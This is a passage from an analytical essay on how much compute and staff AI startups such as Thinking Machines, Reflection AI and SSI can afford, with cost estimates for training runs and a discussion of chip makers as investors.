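The lab released its own first model, Inkling, in July 2026. It is an open-weight model, although Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) warns that later ones may not be. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, gives its size as 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion for each token, and its training data as 45 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

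6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

At 15 to 35 percent of peak speed, Inkling's training run would take 9 million to 21 million H100-hours, or $18 million to $41 million at $2 an hour. A startup with 60 employees and a billion dollars can rent 9,000 H100s for three years, and those would finish the run in 6 to 14 weeks. If the run took the same share of R&D compute spending as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, all the R&D compute behind Inkling cost between $80 million and $430 million, which a lab with $2 billion can afford. The estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows the main phase of training and can take a lot of compute.

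The result was a competent model well behind the leaders. Inkling scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, 13th of about a hundred models. According to FutureSearch, after the index was revised, Inkling scored 25 in October and the smaller Inkling-Small scored 26, while the top five models scored 54 to 58. The open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 46. IBM's *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI* describes Inkling as a model designed for developers to adapt rather than to lead every benchmark, so comparing scores is a little unfair. But a lab that could easily have built the best model would probably have released it.

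Compute alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because Chinese labs with small budgets have done better. Those labs have been training models for longer, whereas Thinking Machines first had to hire a team and write its training software. It also lost several founders. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A large lab can replace a few senior people from within, but a startup may lose the only person who understands part of its work.

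In March 2026 the lab committed to using at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems from early 2027, and Nvidia invested in the lab. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) quotes the companies as calling this a "significant investment". If the gigawatt refers to the servers alone, it could power 480,000 GB300s, slightly more GPUs than Colossus 2 had in June 2026.

Thinking Machines can't pay for the gigawatt with the money it is known to have. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of the earlier GB200s costs about $8.5 billion a year, so $2 billion would last less than three months. The company was reportedly seeking another $5 billion in November 2025, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*, but a year later FutureSearch still listed only "$2B+ raised". FutureSearch therefore treats financing as one of the main uncertainties about how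 much of the gigawatt will be running by the end of 2028.

### Reflection AI

Reflection AI, which Misha Laskin runs, has followed a plan nearly opposite to SSI's. It announced in *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* that it had raised $2 billion and would build frontier open-weight models. It had about 60 employees in the autumn of 2025 and 230 a year later, according to FutureSearch.

Reflection rents its compute. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that from July 2026 it pays SpaceX $150 million a month for GB300s at Colossus 2, under a contract that runs through 2029. That amount would rent 18,000 to 39,000 GPUs, or about 80 to 170 per employee, at the hourly prices that Google and Anthropic appear to pay SpaceX. Reflection also has a contract worth more than $1 billion with the cloud company Nebius.

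The SpaceX contract would cost $6.3 billion over its full term, more than Reflection has raised. But The Next Web (2026) reports that either side can leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months, so Reflection is committed to only a few months of rent at a time. This lets Reflection give up the GPUs if its research fails, but it also lets SpaceX take them back if another customer offers more.

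FutureSearch notes that Reflection's first products, including its coding agent Asimov, ran on other companies' models, and that the release of Reflection's own model, Beam 1.0, slipped from early 2026 to 16 October. FutureSearch gives Beam 1.0's score on the Artificial Analysis index as 30 on one page and 18 on another, both far below the fifth-place model's 54.

Reflection had been paying for the SpaceX GPUs for only three and a half months when it released Beam, and many of its employees were new, so the model isn't a fair test of the company's new compute. A larger model was already in training by 19 November, according to FutureSearch, and should be a better test of what 230 people can do with tens of thousands of GPUs.

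### Fifty employees or 230

SSI has raised about eight times as much money per employee as Reflection. After the Nvidia deal, Levy defended SSI's approach in a post that Dina quotes: "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer."

If SSI now spends $3 billion a year and pays each of its 50 employees $2 million, staff take up 3 percent of its budget. The remaining $2.9 billion would rent about 165,000 H100-equivalents at $2 an hour, or 3,300 per employee, compared with 130 to 170 per employee at OpenAI in 2024.

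Fifty people would probably struggle to use so many GPUs for ordinary experiments. If each experiment takes two days of staff work, they can prepare about 5,500 a year. To keep the cluster 83 percent busy, the average experiment would have to use 220,000 GPU-hours, 22 times as many as the 10,000-GPU-hour experiments in the earlier example. A team this size therefore needs either very large experiments or AI agents that can set up many small ones.

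The formula for research effort also suggests that SSI should hire. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff is 1 and compute has a weight of two thirds, the ideal share of the budget to spend on staff is one third. Spending 3 percent instead gives 41 percent less research effort for the same money.

SSI's founders might reply that the formula treats all researchers alike and ignores the time large teams spend coordinating. If SSI's researchers are exceptionally good at choosing experiments, adding average ones could slow them down. But Sutskever's remarks partly support hiring more people. Asked what a lab would gain from many copies of him, he said he expected diminishing returns because research benefits from people who think differently. A team of fifty has a limited range of views. SSI's secrecy also means it misses ideas and criticism from outsiders who might have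 read its papers.

### Research that rejects the current approach

Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs are the closest examples of startups with a billion dollars. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, founded Ineffable in late 2025 and raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. He wants AI to learn from its own experience, and compares human data to a fossil fuel. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, founded around the same time, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to FutureSearch. LeCun doesn't believe language models can reach human-level intelligence, and his company works on world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

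A new approach can make a small budget go further. The first experiments can be small because nobody has tried the obvious ones, and the lab doesn't have to match a rival's latest language model to show progress. But a new approach can still be expensive. Sutskever told Patel that reinforcement learning on long tasks takes a lot of compute for the amount a model learns, which may be a problem for Ineffable. The company has arranged to use what FutureSearch calls one of the largest clusters of next-generation Nvidia chips on Google Cloud, so it apparently expects to need many GPUs.

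FutureSearch thinks investors in such companies are in effect betting that language models will stop improving. If Google, Meta and xAI can't keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, it argues, a startup with a fraction of their compute has little chance unless the current approach stops producing better models. Its median forecast is that SSI will have a frontier model in April 2031, Ineffable in October 2036 and AMI in June 2039.

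The argument is reasonable for a startup that uses the leaders' methods, but weaker for one that doesn't, because the leaders' extra GPUs help less if they are testing the wrong ideas. The forecast dates add little evidence. SSI's interval runs from November 2027 to July 2039, and a forecast that starts from each company's money and compute can't show that these decide who succeeds. Ineffable and AMI are only about a year old, so their lack of published results is also weak evidence.

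### Chip makers as investors

Nvidia has invested in SSI, Thinking Machines, Reflection and Ineffable. Google has invested in Ineffable, and Google's parent, Alphabet, has invested in SSI. Google Cloud rents chips to both SSI and Ineffable. Google has a larger role at Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean and three others founded in August 2026 to automate machine-learning research. Discovery Loop is still raising its first round, but Google is its founding investor and will reportedly supply its compute for at least the first year.

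Investment from a chip maker appeals to startups because it can bring access to chips as well as cash. In 2026, chips were scarce even for customers with money. The chip maker's engineers may also help the startup, and Nvidia's agreements with SSI and Thinking Machines both include technical collaboration.

Much of the money can return to the investor. The Next Web reports that Nvidia put about $800 million into Reflection. That would pay for a little over five months of Reflection's rent at Colossus 2, where it uses GPUs that SpaceX bought from Nvidia. For SSI, which had relied mainly on Google's TPUs for more than a year, accepting Nvidia's money also meant making what Sutskever called a "big bet on the Vera Rubin platform". Its engineers will probably have to adapt software they wrote for TPUs, which is a lot of work for a company of 50 people.

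These deals make funding totals a poor guide to what a startup can spend on researchers. A startup can divide a billion dollars from a venture capital fund between staff and GPUs as it likes, but if a chip supplier invests the billion on the understanding that most of it will go on the supplier's chips, the startup can't easily use it to hire. SSI's very high spending on compute per employee may therefore reflect who was willing to fund it as well as its founders' belief in small teams.
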